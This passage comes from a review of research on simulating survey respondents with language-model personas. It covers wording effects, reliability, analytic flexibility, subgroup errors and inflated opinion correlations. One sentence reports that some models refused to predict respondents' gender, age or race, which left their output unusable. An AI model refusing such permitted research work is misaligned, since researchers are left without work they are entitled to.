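Kim and Cho then restored the original wording and shuffled the questionnaire's 36 items separately for each of Gemini's personas. Among personas that used streaming services, short-form use rose from 33.4% to 60.1%. Repeated runs in the original order differed by at most 2.8 points on any item, so random variation can't explain the increase. It may be partly because the short-form item had originally come right after questions about streaming and YouTube.

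The average error over all eight services fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, so a study that reported just the average would have looked fairly robust to question order, even though one of its estimates had almost doubled.

### Whether people would have moved too

Kim and Cho did not test the two wordings on real Koreans, and "OTT" might have confused some of them too. The form of a question also affects people's answers. They may favour the first options on a printed list and the last options when the list is read aloud, and some tend to agree with any statement they are given. A good simulation should change its answers where people change theirs, so sensitivity to wording is a fault only when it differs from human sensitivity.

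In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues tested language models with pairs of survey questions, one original and one altered. Some alterations, such as reversing the options or removing "don't know", were known to shift people's answers, while others, such as typos, normally do not. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the test covered nine models and 2,578 pairs, and the models generally did not show the human pattern. Training on human feedback, a common part of instruction tuning, made models less sensitive to the alterations that shift people's answers and more sensitive to those that don't. The same summary cites later work by Braun, who found that models answering in English leaned towards "No", whereas people lean towards agreement.

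*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) made the comparison more direct by giving the same altered instructions to people and to five open models. Both labeled texts, for instance by how offensive they were or which emotion they expressed. For each of these two tasks, ten American annotators labeled every text under each of ten versions of the instructions. Using a different set of labels changed both people's and models' answers. Typos and a reversed order of labels changed the models' answers more than people's.

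The result for new labels is useful because a study without human annotators would have counted those shifts as model failures. But Li and colleagues chose six of the altered versions by how much they had changed the models' answers, from most to least, so the ten versions are not a fair sample of the changes a researcher might make. Li and colleagues also gave the models no personas.

Models can also fail to change their answers when a question's meaning changes. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues (2025) that slightly reworded moral scenarios to change their meaning. People adjusted their judgments, while the models gave nearly identical ratings. A robustness test that gives higher scores for unchanged answers would have ranked the models above the people.

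### Repeating the same study

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr asked whether simulated samples give the same results when a study is repeated. They fielded a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with a human sample for each, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Altogether they had 11,648 observations of 123 variables. Their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*, gives the main results for three ways of generating respondents:

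| Sample | Average rate of passing the consistency checks between waves |
|---|---|
| All respondents generated in batches from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then expanded into a full sample | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The third method was almost as consistent as the human samples. But average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, while product perceptions, multi-item scales and relationships between variables were much less stable.

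In the language of measurement, the samples became reliable without becoming valid. Enlarging such a sample only makes its wrong figures look more precise.

A less consistent model can be more accurate. When Kim and Cho collected five answers per persona, differences between personas accounted for 84% of the variance in Gemini's answers but only 34% in EXAONE's. The rest came from the same persona answering differently each time. EXAONE was still closer to the survey, with an average error of 13.8 points against Gemini's 17.0. Most of its inconsistency averaged out over thousands of personas, while Gemini's more consistent errors remained.

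Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded a published figure for human test-retest reliability, so a high reliability score does little to distinguish a good simulation from a bad one.

### Changing the model version

Weekly waves can't show what happens when a developer replaces a model. A second study, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), gave the profiles of the same 100 Lithuanian employees to 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models answered 68 items about work, and a combined score measured how closely each simulated sample resembled the human one in distributions, correlations and group differences.

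The researchers could compare successive releases in ten product lines. In five, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than the margin of noise, and it did not score higher by that much in any of the ten. They had reached some of the older models through a different service. They also ran all the models with minimal reasoning, and the newer ones might do better with more. Despite these limitations, the result is evidence against assuming that an upgrade will improve a simulation, and validating one version does not show that the next is valid. A provider can also change a hosted model without renaming it, and Bisbee and colleagues had already warned of drift over time.

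### The researcher's choices

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose all these settings, and usually several choices are defensible. This freedom to choose is called analytic flexibility. It is dangerous when a researcher tries several settings and reports the one that worked, or uses only one and never learns that another would have led to a different conclusion.

Cummins measured the effect in two studies. The first simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and the other on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins varied the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the items were presented all at once, one scale at a time or one by one. Nine models with two or four settings each gave 28 combinations. Combining these with three levels of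 detail and three ways of presenting the items brought the total to 252.

Among the real people, the two scales correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from -0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and changing only this setting gave a correlation of 0.00 at 0.5 and -0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could have defended any of the three settings, and so could have reported a positive relationship, a negative one or none.

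The human correlation is itself uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, so Cummins checked how much this mattered. He repeatedly split the people into two random halves, and the correlation in one half typically missed that in the other by 0.24. The simulations did hardly worse, typically missing by 0.26. On average, only 45% of the settings came closer than the human half did, but at least one came closer in 99.7% of the splits. With that many settings to choose from, a researcher can almost always find one that seems to work. The setting that most often beat the human half used no demographic information, so its success is not evidence that personas work.

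A good result on one measure also did not predict a good result on another. Settings that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the scales. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) cites this finding to support its approach of choosing the test according to what the sample is for.

In the second study, Cummins repeated the test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one survey answer from a respondent's other answers. He used 500 respondents and 66 combinations of newer models, settings, prompt styles and background information. For each combination, he measured how strongly pairs of questions were associated in the simulated data and in the human data, then correlated the two sets of values. The correlation was 0.72 for the original GPT-3 sample and ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 for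 the new samples, with a median of 0.58.

Thirteen of the 66 combinations produced too little usable output to score, partly because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Leaving out those three questions made it possible to score all 66 and widened the range to between 0.01 and 0.86. The best model and settings here, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information, had done worse than most in the first study, so researchers can't assume that a setting that worked in one study will work in another.

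### Proposed safeguards

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance, and ideally preregister, what the silicon sample is for, which human data they will compare it with and how they will measure success. Preregistration means filing a dated plan before seeing the results. It offers weaker protection here than in a human study, because a researcher can privately run the whole simulation in an afternoon and then register the version that worked.

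The second recommendation, which is harder to evade, is that researchers list the plausible settings, run all of them and publish the full spread of results, known as a specification curve. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that makes this easier by automatically shuffling or reversing questions and options and changing the answer labels. A curve still covers only the settings that researchers thought to include, and a wide one doesn't show which result is right.

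Cummins proposes choosing a setting by splitting the human data, picking the setting that does best on one half and testing it on the other. In his second study, the chosen setting scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the other. In his first study, the chosen setting reproduced the human correlation with an error of 0.003 on one half, but gave -0.02 on the other, where the human correlation was 0.36. Forty-odd people were too few to choose a setting on. The method needs a substantial human sample, and Cummins asks why a researcher who must collect one anyway would not put the remaining effort into collecting more human data.

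## Comparisons with survey results for populations and groups

Survey organisations already have the human data needed for such a check. In 2026 two of them, the Pew Research Center and the polling firm Verasight, compared silicon samples with surveys of real people, and academic researchers have done the same with public survey data. Some of these comparisons cover toplines, and others cover the answers of groups such as Republicans or people over 60. A silicon sample can match the toplines well even when it matches the answers of groups poorly.

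### Toplines

In an influential early test, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on the demographic and political characteristics of respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, and asked how each persona felt about various social and political groups. According to 50+1, a website that collects polls, ChatGPT could sometimes reproduce broad averages, but its answers varied too little, and the relationships estimated from them often differed from those in the human survey.

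Researchers usually express such relationships as regression coefficients, which measure how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of these studies, 48% of the coefficients were wrong, and many of the wrong ones had the opposite sign. A researcher could therefore get the average feeling towards a group right and still conclude that older people like that group more when they like it less. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

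ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but newer tests have found similar problems. Pew used richer personas than most studies do. It built digital twins of its survey panelists by giving a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asking it to complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026). *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to another chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the twins also made some answers look nearly universal and tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

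Verasight has published the most detailed figures. The firm sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But it documents its method, and in its later tests it tried to build the best simulation it could.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points in the first test, depending on the model. In a later test with GPT-5.2, the average error was 14.5 points per answer option across 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other topics. On a question about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes, one simulation put the wrong side in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

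Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, then tried a more elaborate method. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records and used statistical models, trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews, to give each one a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of the economy and a set of news habits. GPT-5.4 stated how likely each of these simulated people was to give each answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results as they would weight an ordinary poll. The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly by question:

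| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, D.C. | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

To estimate how much error to expect from a real poll, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 respondents from their interviews and measured how much each sample's results differed from the full data. The simulation was about as accurate as these samples on the first two questions in the table, but much less accurate on most of the others. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

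GPT-5.4 may have contributed little to the good results on the first two questions. Morris and colleagues note that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in the answers to both, and the personas contained all three, so an ordinary statistical model given the same facts would probably have done well. The comparison also favored the simulation, because the personas' attitudes came from the same interviews as the survey figures used to score them.

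### A test on an election that had not happened yet

A model's training data may include the results of old polls and elections, which makes tests on them too easy. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight avoided this problem by simulating voters in 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the election. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a population model that they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification. They used GPT-6 Sol to estimate each persona's vote probabilities, and later compared the forecasts with preliminary results and with polling averages from the same date as the forecasts.

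| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root-mean-square error is an average that gives extra weight to large errors. An error of 8.3 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each candidate's vote share.

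The polls did slightly better on all three measures. Part of the difference comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation (the square root of 8.3² − 5.7²) and 5.1 for the polls. One extra correct winner in fourteen races is too small a difference to be meaningful. Not all of the simulation's accuracy came from GPT-6 Sol, because the personas were drawn from a population adjusted to the 2024 results.

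Models' estimates of public opinion often err in a consistent direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, a February 2026 paper cited by 50+1, compared models' daily estimates with good polls from the 2024 campaign and found "systematic directional miscalibration".

### What the persona adds

A simulation that uses personas might match a survey's overall results poorly and still do better than the same model without personas. The World Values Survey study by Taday Morocho and colleagues compared two models with and without personas, using 31 questions and more than 2,300 American respondents. Qwen3-4B matched people's answers only slightly more often with a persona, as reported earlier, and Llama-2-13B's match rate fell from 37.0% to 36.6%. Neither change was statistically significant.

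These averages combine many questions on which the persona made almost no difference with a few on which it made a large one. On confidence in the United Nations, for instance, both models matched more people's exact answers with a persona than without one. Qwen's answers also moved closer to people's on the answer scale, on average. Llama's did not, so larger errors on other answers must have offset its extra exact matches.

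Adding a persona also had mixed effects across groups. Qwen's match with survey answers rose from 40.3% to 40.7% for White respondents and from 35.2% to 36.8% for Black respondents. Llama's fell from 38.0% to 37.3% for White respondents and rose from 33.7% to 33.9% for Black respondents, so the difference between the groups narrowed mainly because the model did worse for White respondents. The largest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups, one of which had four farm owners, and changes in groups that small may be due to chance.

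Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Taday Morocho and colleagues also used only one prompt wording and collected one answer per respondent and question. They scored matches with individual people, so they could have missed an improvement in the overall survey results.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) directly compared newer models' overall results with those of human surveys. The researchers had GPT-6 Sol choose between two positions on eight policy questions in the role of 640 South Korean personas, each with demographic details and a written life story. The human answers came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The table shows the percentage choosing the first position on four of the questions as the researchers added information about the persona.

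| First position, and the alternative | No persona | "South Korean citizen" | Demographics | Demographics and life story | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for floods and heat waves, or expand renewable energy | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Develop renewable-energy technology, or recycling technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Support families through tax benefits, or through cash | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 56 |
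| Promote flexible work for parents, or raise the cap on parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| **Average gap from the survey, all eight questions** | **41 points** | **39 points** | **30 points** | **31 points** | |

Here the demographics did help, reducing the average gap by about a quarter. But GPT-6 Sol's answers without a persona were nearly unanimous on most questions, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the remaining gap of 30 points is very large. The life story barely changed the average gap but greatly changed some answers. For example, support for renewable-energy technology fell from 76%, well above the survey figure, to 12%, well below it.

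The other five models were 23 to 31 points from the survey. GPT-4.1-mini, at 30 points, was about as close as the much newer GPT-6 Sol. Jang and colleagues turned reasoning off in all six models, and some might do better with it on.

The human respondents had also answered a different kind of question, in which they ranked their choices from a list of five to nine options. The researchers then converted the rankings into support for one of two positions. To check whether this caused the gap, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol's personas the original questionnaire. On the seven questions they could compare, the average gap was 31 points, compared with 29 in the two-position version. On housing, 98.8% of the personas put building homes specifically for these families among their top two choices, while 33.7% of the human respondents did.

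### Errors within groups

A simulation's overall result can look accurate because errors in different groups cancel out. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, and a simulation gives 75% and 25%. If the two parties are the same size, actual and simulated overall support are both 50%, even though the simulated figure for each party is off by 15 points.

In the 16-question test by Morris and colleagues, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. The simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough and the simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough. The way the researchers built the personas may be part of the cause. They predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, so some simulated Democrats may have received a conservative ideology or a vote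 for Trump. Such mismatches would pull the parties' results towards the middle even if GPT-5.4 answered accurately for each persona.

Verasight's simpler early test, which took party directly from real respondents, had large group errors as well. Its overall estimates on common political questions were within about four points, but errors reached 30 points in the smallest groups, according to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. Estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average. In a follow-up, the researchers added voting records and each person's opinion on tariffs. Some estimates improved and others got worse, and *Synthetic Sampling Report II* warns that extra information can reduce accuracy.

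*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than simply assuming that every group matched the survey's overall result.

Ratto also found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Policy researchers may particularly want to hear from these people. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an earlier test of 18 models against a large American election survey, likewise found weak results for groups and large differences between models.

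A simulation that got the size of each group's support wrong could still be useful if it showed which groups are more supportive. In the Korean study, GPT-6 Sol's personas couldn't do this reliably either. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women, on a single question. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 comparisons, reversed it in 51, and tied in the other 10. No other model matched the direction in more than 51.

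Many of the real differences were small, so the surveys may have the direction wrong in some cases. The larger differences are a fairer test, but GPT-6 Sol did no better on them. Of the 39 differences over five points, it matched the direction of 14 and reversed 19. The same people appear in several comparisons, so this isn't strong evidence that the model does worse than chance, but the results give researchers no reason to trust the direction of a simulated difference on these questions.

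### Groups that look too different or too alike

Studies seem to disagree about how models distort group differences. Pew found that models exaggerated them, and so did Chen and colleagues, who tested four models on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. When they used the simulations to choose which group to target, as a marketing team might, the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and identified the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the cross-cultural questions, the models showed a split between groups that didn't exist among real people.

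Wang and colleagues found instead that models made groups look more alike than they are. They tested fourteen models on questions about economic inequality from a Pew survey, and eleven of these on a second survey about national identity and citizenship. Each model received a respondent's demographic record and eight of that person's earlier answers. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but reduced or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

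Separating the gap between groups from the spread of answers within each group can remove much of this disagreement. In the made-up example below, two groups of equal size answer two yes-or-no questions.

| | Group A: yes | Group B: yes | Gap between groups | Chance that two members of the same group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 52% |
| Question 1, simulation | 96% | 4% | 92 points | 92% |
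| Question 2, real people | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% |
| Question 2, simulation | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 94% |

On both questions, the simulation wrongly gives nearly everyone in a group that group's most common answer. The two groups' majorities disagree on the first question, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 92. The majorities agree on the second question, so the gap almost disappears. Too little spread within groups can therefore make groups look too different on one question and too alike on another. If the simulation also swapped the two majorities on the first question, the gap would be just as large but reversed.

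Jang and colleagues directly measured how much answers vary within demographic groups. They took pairs of the same sex, age group, education and region and checked whether both members had given the same first and second choices on a questionnaire item with eight or nine options. Pairs of real people gave the same two choices 4% to 8% of the time, while pairs of GPT-6 Sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. The personas had different life stories, but their answers still varied far less than those of real people with the same demographics.

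The choice of measure also makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Besides comparing gaps, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. For political leaning and confidence in banks, for example, the share was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models. This share also rises when people within each group answer more alike, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models greatly exaggerate political differences.

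The share of variation in answers explained by group membership can rise even when the gap between group averages shrinks. Suppose two groups of equal size average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. The variance is 0.04 between the groups and 1.44 within them, so group membership explains 0.04 / 1.48, or about 3%, of the variation. Now suppose that in a simulation 90% of each group answer 3, while the remaining 10% answer 4 in one group and 2 in the other. The averages are 3.1 and 2.9, half as far apart as before. But the variance is now 0.01 between the groups and 0.09 within them, so group membership explains 10% of the variation. One study could accurately report that this simulation makes the groups too similar, while another could accurately report that it makes group membership explain too much of the variation in answers.

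Measurement explains only part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found inflated gaps as well as inflated shares. Ratto found that the same models exaggerated differences on some topics and flattened them on others. On some questions, the models erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences while sharpening differences by education, sex and race. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

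How a simulation records answers may explain some of the rest. If a persona has a 60% chance of voting Democratic, a simulation that records probabilities counts 0.6 of a Democratic vote. One that always takes the likeliest answer counts a whole vote, which pushes groups towards unanimity. Wang and colleagues and Verasight used probabilities and found differences between groups that were too small, while Pew's twins filled in questionnaires and had differences that were too large. The pattern is only loose, because the studies also used different questions, models and personas, and Chen and colleagues used both kinds of prompt.

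Researchers can also check whether a model adds group differences without good reason. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one demographic detail at a time in a simulated respondent's profile. They found that the models' answers changed in response to every detail, and they warn that this creates demographic effects with no support in human data. A company that used simulated respondents to check a product for bias might find a bias that came from the simulation, or miss one that exists among its customers.

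### Polarised questions with many past polls

Personas do best on questions that pollsters ask often and that divide people along party lines. Examples include the results for Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, and GPT-3's success in predicting how strong partisans had voted. Simulated differences between groups can also be informative on these questions. In the Senate test, Verasight's estimates for simulated groups correlated at 0.79 with those from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences right but made them too small. It did worst for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are harder to infer from party.

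Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast in South Korea. They built 498 personas from the records of people surveyed in 2017 about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Unlike the personas in their main study, these included the person's political party. When support among real groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive group, but their estimates of the level of support were inaccurate. Among real people who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction, while the six models' estimates ranged from 29% to 89%.

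Personas can also fail to match survey results on divisive subjects that pollsters have asked about for decades. In an American version of the main study, 97% of GPT-6 Sol's personas chose the first of two positions on abortion, compared with 61% of people in Pew's surveys. On environmental regulation, the figures were 100% and 61%. The personas came from a dataset designed to match census statistics. The census does not record party affiliation, the best predictor of people's views, so the model may not have had that information.

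A simulation that reproduces a familiar difference between groups may be relying on the demographic label alone. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the model one respondent's earlier answers together with the demographic profile of another respondent, chosen at random. They then grouped the model's new answers in two ways, by the profile in the prompt and by the real demographics of the person who had given the earlier answers. Grouping by the profile showed more of the differences between groups, so the differences came mainly from the label rather than the earlier answers.

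Supplying the right person's profile improved comparisons between groups, while a stranger's profile did not, but the differences still depended more on the group label than on the individual. Survey researchers often validate a simulation by checking that it reproduces known differences, such as the one between Democrats and Republicans on a well-known issue. A model can pass that check by giving every Republican a typical Republican answer, and then answer wrongly on a new issue that divides Republicans.

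## Comparisons of how opinions hang together

A silicon sample can match the overall human results on every question and still be wrong about which opinions go together in the same person. Much survey research depends on these connections. A party strategist may want to know whether voters who support a carbon tax also support stricter rules for banks, and a psychologist may want to know whether employees who welcome change are also more engaged in their work. In the made-up example below, half the population supports each of two policies.

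| | Support both | Support only the first | Support only the second | Support neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Simulation | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.8 |

The overall results for each policy are identical in the real and simulated groups. But a researcher who knows a person's view on one policy can correctly guess their view on the other 60% of the time for real people and 90% of the time for simulated ones.

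In the test by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 came close to reproducing the associations between people's answers, but its prompts included each respondent's real answers to other questions. Most personas contain only demographics and perhaps a party, so the associations between opinions have to come from the model itself.

### How loosely people's opinions are linked

Political scientists call the strength of these links constraint. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that constraint is weak in the general public. Most people form opinions issue by issue, and mainly those who follow politics closely hold a consistent set of views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) summarises this literature and uses it to diagnose what goes wrong in silicon samples.

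Weak links between people's opinions can have two causes. People may hold stable but unusual combinations of views, or they may answer partly at random because they have no firm opinion. Converse emphasised the lack of firm opinions, while Christopher Achen and others later attributed part of the apparent instability to measurement error. In one of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, people answered the same questions again after ten days, and only 8.1% of their answers crossed the scale's midpoint. At least on those questions, stable views explain much of the weakness in the links, so a good simulation would need personas who disagree with their party on some issues and keep disagreeing when asked again.

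### Simulated opinions line up too well

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items. They gave the models demographic personas and measured constraint by the share of variance that the first principal component explains. This component combines all the items into one score, weighted so that the score varies as much as possible from person to person. In politics it often resembles a left-right scale. If the items were unrelated, the component would explain 1/52 of the variance, or about 2%. If every pair of items correlated at 0.1, it would explain 12%, and at 0.3 it would explain 31%. The larger the share, the better a single score predicts a person's answers across all the items.

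Constraint was much higher in the models than among people, and a second measure, based on how well the items predict one another overall, gave the same result. The models put too much weight on the main dimension and missed secondary ones. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the demographic traits in the persona, constraint fell far more in the models than in the human data. So the models' answers were correlated largely because they depended on the same few demographic traits.

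Bang and colleagues studied cross-issue correlation, or how strongly answers on one issue, such as climate policy, predict answers on an unrelated one, such as veterans' health care. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. The table shows the results as multiples of the human figure, with ranges for models tested on all three surveys.

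| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol (one survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-issue correlation | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of answer variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |

Two samples of real people differed by at most 8% on cross-issue correlation, so chance can't explain figures like these. Even after Bang and colleagues adjusted the models' answers to match the human topline on every item in the ten-day survey, cross-issue correlation was still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma.

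GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the three models and the furthest from people on every measure. But it gave all of a persona's answers in one reply, while the researchers read the open models' probabilities for each item separately. Earlier answers in the reply may have influenced later ones, so the result does not show that more capable models are worse in general.

Some links come out too weak. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites work on misinformation by Choi and colleagues, whose simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing a false story and intending to share it. They also gave too little weight to the characteristics of people's social networks, which mattered most in the human data. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports a similarly weakened link between skill in handling numbers and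 a choice between gambles. The correlation was about 0.28 among people but about 0.11 for an OpenAI model with demographic personas. Models may exaggerate links that fit a familiar picture of a person, though these few examples can't establish that.

### Several respondents in one reply

Researchers sometimes save time and money by asking a model to answer for many personas at once. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) tested how this affects correlations. Two open models generated answers for 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, either one person at a time or ten at a time, with everything else the same. The prompts included three examples of other people's profiles and real answers.

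Among real people, the average absolute correlation between two items within a country was 0.19. It was about 0.36 in both models when they answered for one person at a time. When they answered for ten people per reply, it rose to 0.46 in Qwen3.8-27B and 0.60 in Llama-3.3-70B.

To find out whether earlier respondents' answers caused the change, Robinson wrote the first nine respondents' answers himself and had the model generate only the tenth. Each of the nine had a body mass index and a number of minutes spent sitting per day. In one version the heavier people sat more, and in the other the same numbers were paired so that the heavier people sat less. Over many repetitions, the correlation among Qwen's tenth respondents was 0.96 after the first version and −0.67 after the second. The profiles and the distribution of each variable were identical in both versions, so the pairing of the earlier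 answers must have caused the reversal.

The models were good at reproducing which items go together. Even with ten people per reply, the ranking of the correlations from weakest to strongest agreed closely with the human ranking, at 0.86 to 0.87 where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the error was in the strength of the correlations. Multiplying them all by a single number, chosen using the human data, cut the average error from 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Llama to about 0.10.

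Anything that weakens all the correlations will therefore reduce the correlation error, whether or not it makes the simulated people more realistic. Answering for one person at a time gave better correlations but slightly worse distributions for individual items.

### Why adding randomness is a poor repair

Users of persona prompts often try to get more varied answers by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story. These changes can lower cross-issue correlation, but Bang and colleagues show that they do so largely by making each simulated person less consistent.

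Suppose each answer consists of a stable opinion plus independent random noise. The correlation between two items is then the correlation between the stable opinions, multiplied by the square root of the product of the two items' test-retest reliabilities. If a simulation's stable opinions correlate at 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.20. If the human correlation is also 0.20, a researcher may think the simulation is right, when noise has halved a correlation that was twice as strong as it should be.

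The table shows how this worked for Qwen on the ten-day survey. Bang and colleagues had first adjusted the answers to match the human results within each party. They made the last persona more consistent by "sharpening" it, or concentrating its probability on its most likely answers.

| Persona | Cross-issue correlation (people = 1) | Test-retest reliability (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 1.21 | 0.52 |
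| Demographics, higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Diversity instruction | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Diversity instruction, sharpened | 1.59 | 0.93 |

With the diversity instruction, cross-issue correlation looks almost perfect, but only if the personas don't have to answer as consistently as people do. Across all the usual remedies, Qwen's reliability was 33% to 59% of the human level. If a simulated panel had been interviewed twice, 14.9% to 18.1% of answers would have changed sides, about twice the figure for real people. A researcher could have mistaken the extra changes for a shift in public opinion.

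Earlier tests found option probabilities too concentrated, but here they seem too spread out. Both can be true because the earlier tests compared the probabilities with a group's answers, which should be spread over the options, while this comparison is with one person's answers, which should be much the same on two occasions.

Randomness was less of a problem in the other two models. With the diversity instruction, Gemma's reliability stayed at 90% of the human level, but its cross-issue correlation was still 1.72 times the human level. GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled answers were at least as reliable as people's. The instruction reduced its unadjusted cross-issue correlation only from 4.6 to 4.1 times the human level, and made its answers for members of the same party even more alike.

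### Personas with lasting differences

Bang and colleagues propose to give each persona differences that stay the same from question to question and from one interview to the next. They call the result Latent-Predisposition Personas, and build it in four steps:

1. They add hidden traits to the demographic profile, drawn at random rather than taken from any respondent's answers. Each persona gets a level of political engagement (25% high, 35% middle, 40% low) and a rating of how important each of six values is, such as tradition or security. It also gets a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics. Highly engaged personas have no stated deviations from their party's line. Those in the middle have them on about half of the issues, and those with low engagement on about four in five, in keeping with Converse's account.
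2. The model reads the whole persona and assigns a probability to each answer option.
3. They sharpen these probabilities by raising them to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescaling them to sum to one. A split of 60/40 becomes about 94/6, which raises the chance of the same answer on two occasions from 52% to 88%.
4. They calibrate the answers, moving them up or down the scale until the overall shares match human toplines. In the main version they do this separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The method largely keeps the order of the personas on each item, so most of the links between items survive.

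One of the resulting personas is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate policy, noticeably more liberal on bank regulation and noticeably more conservative on taxes.

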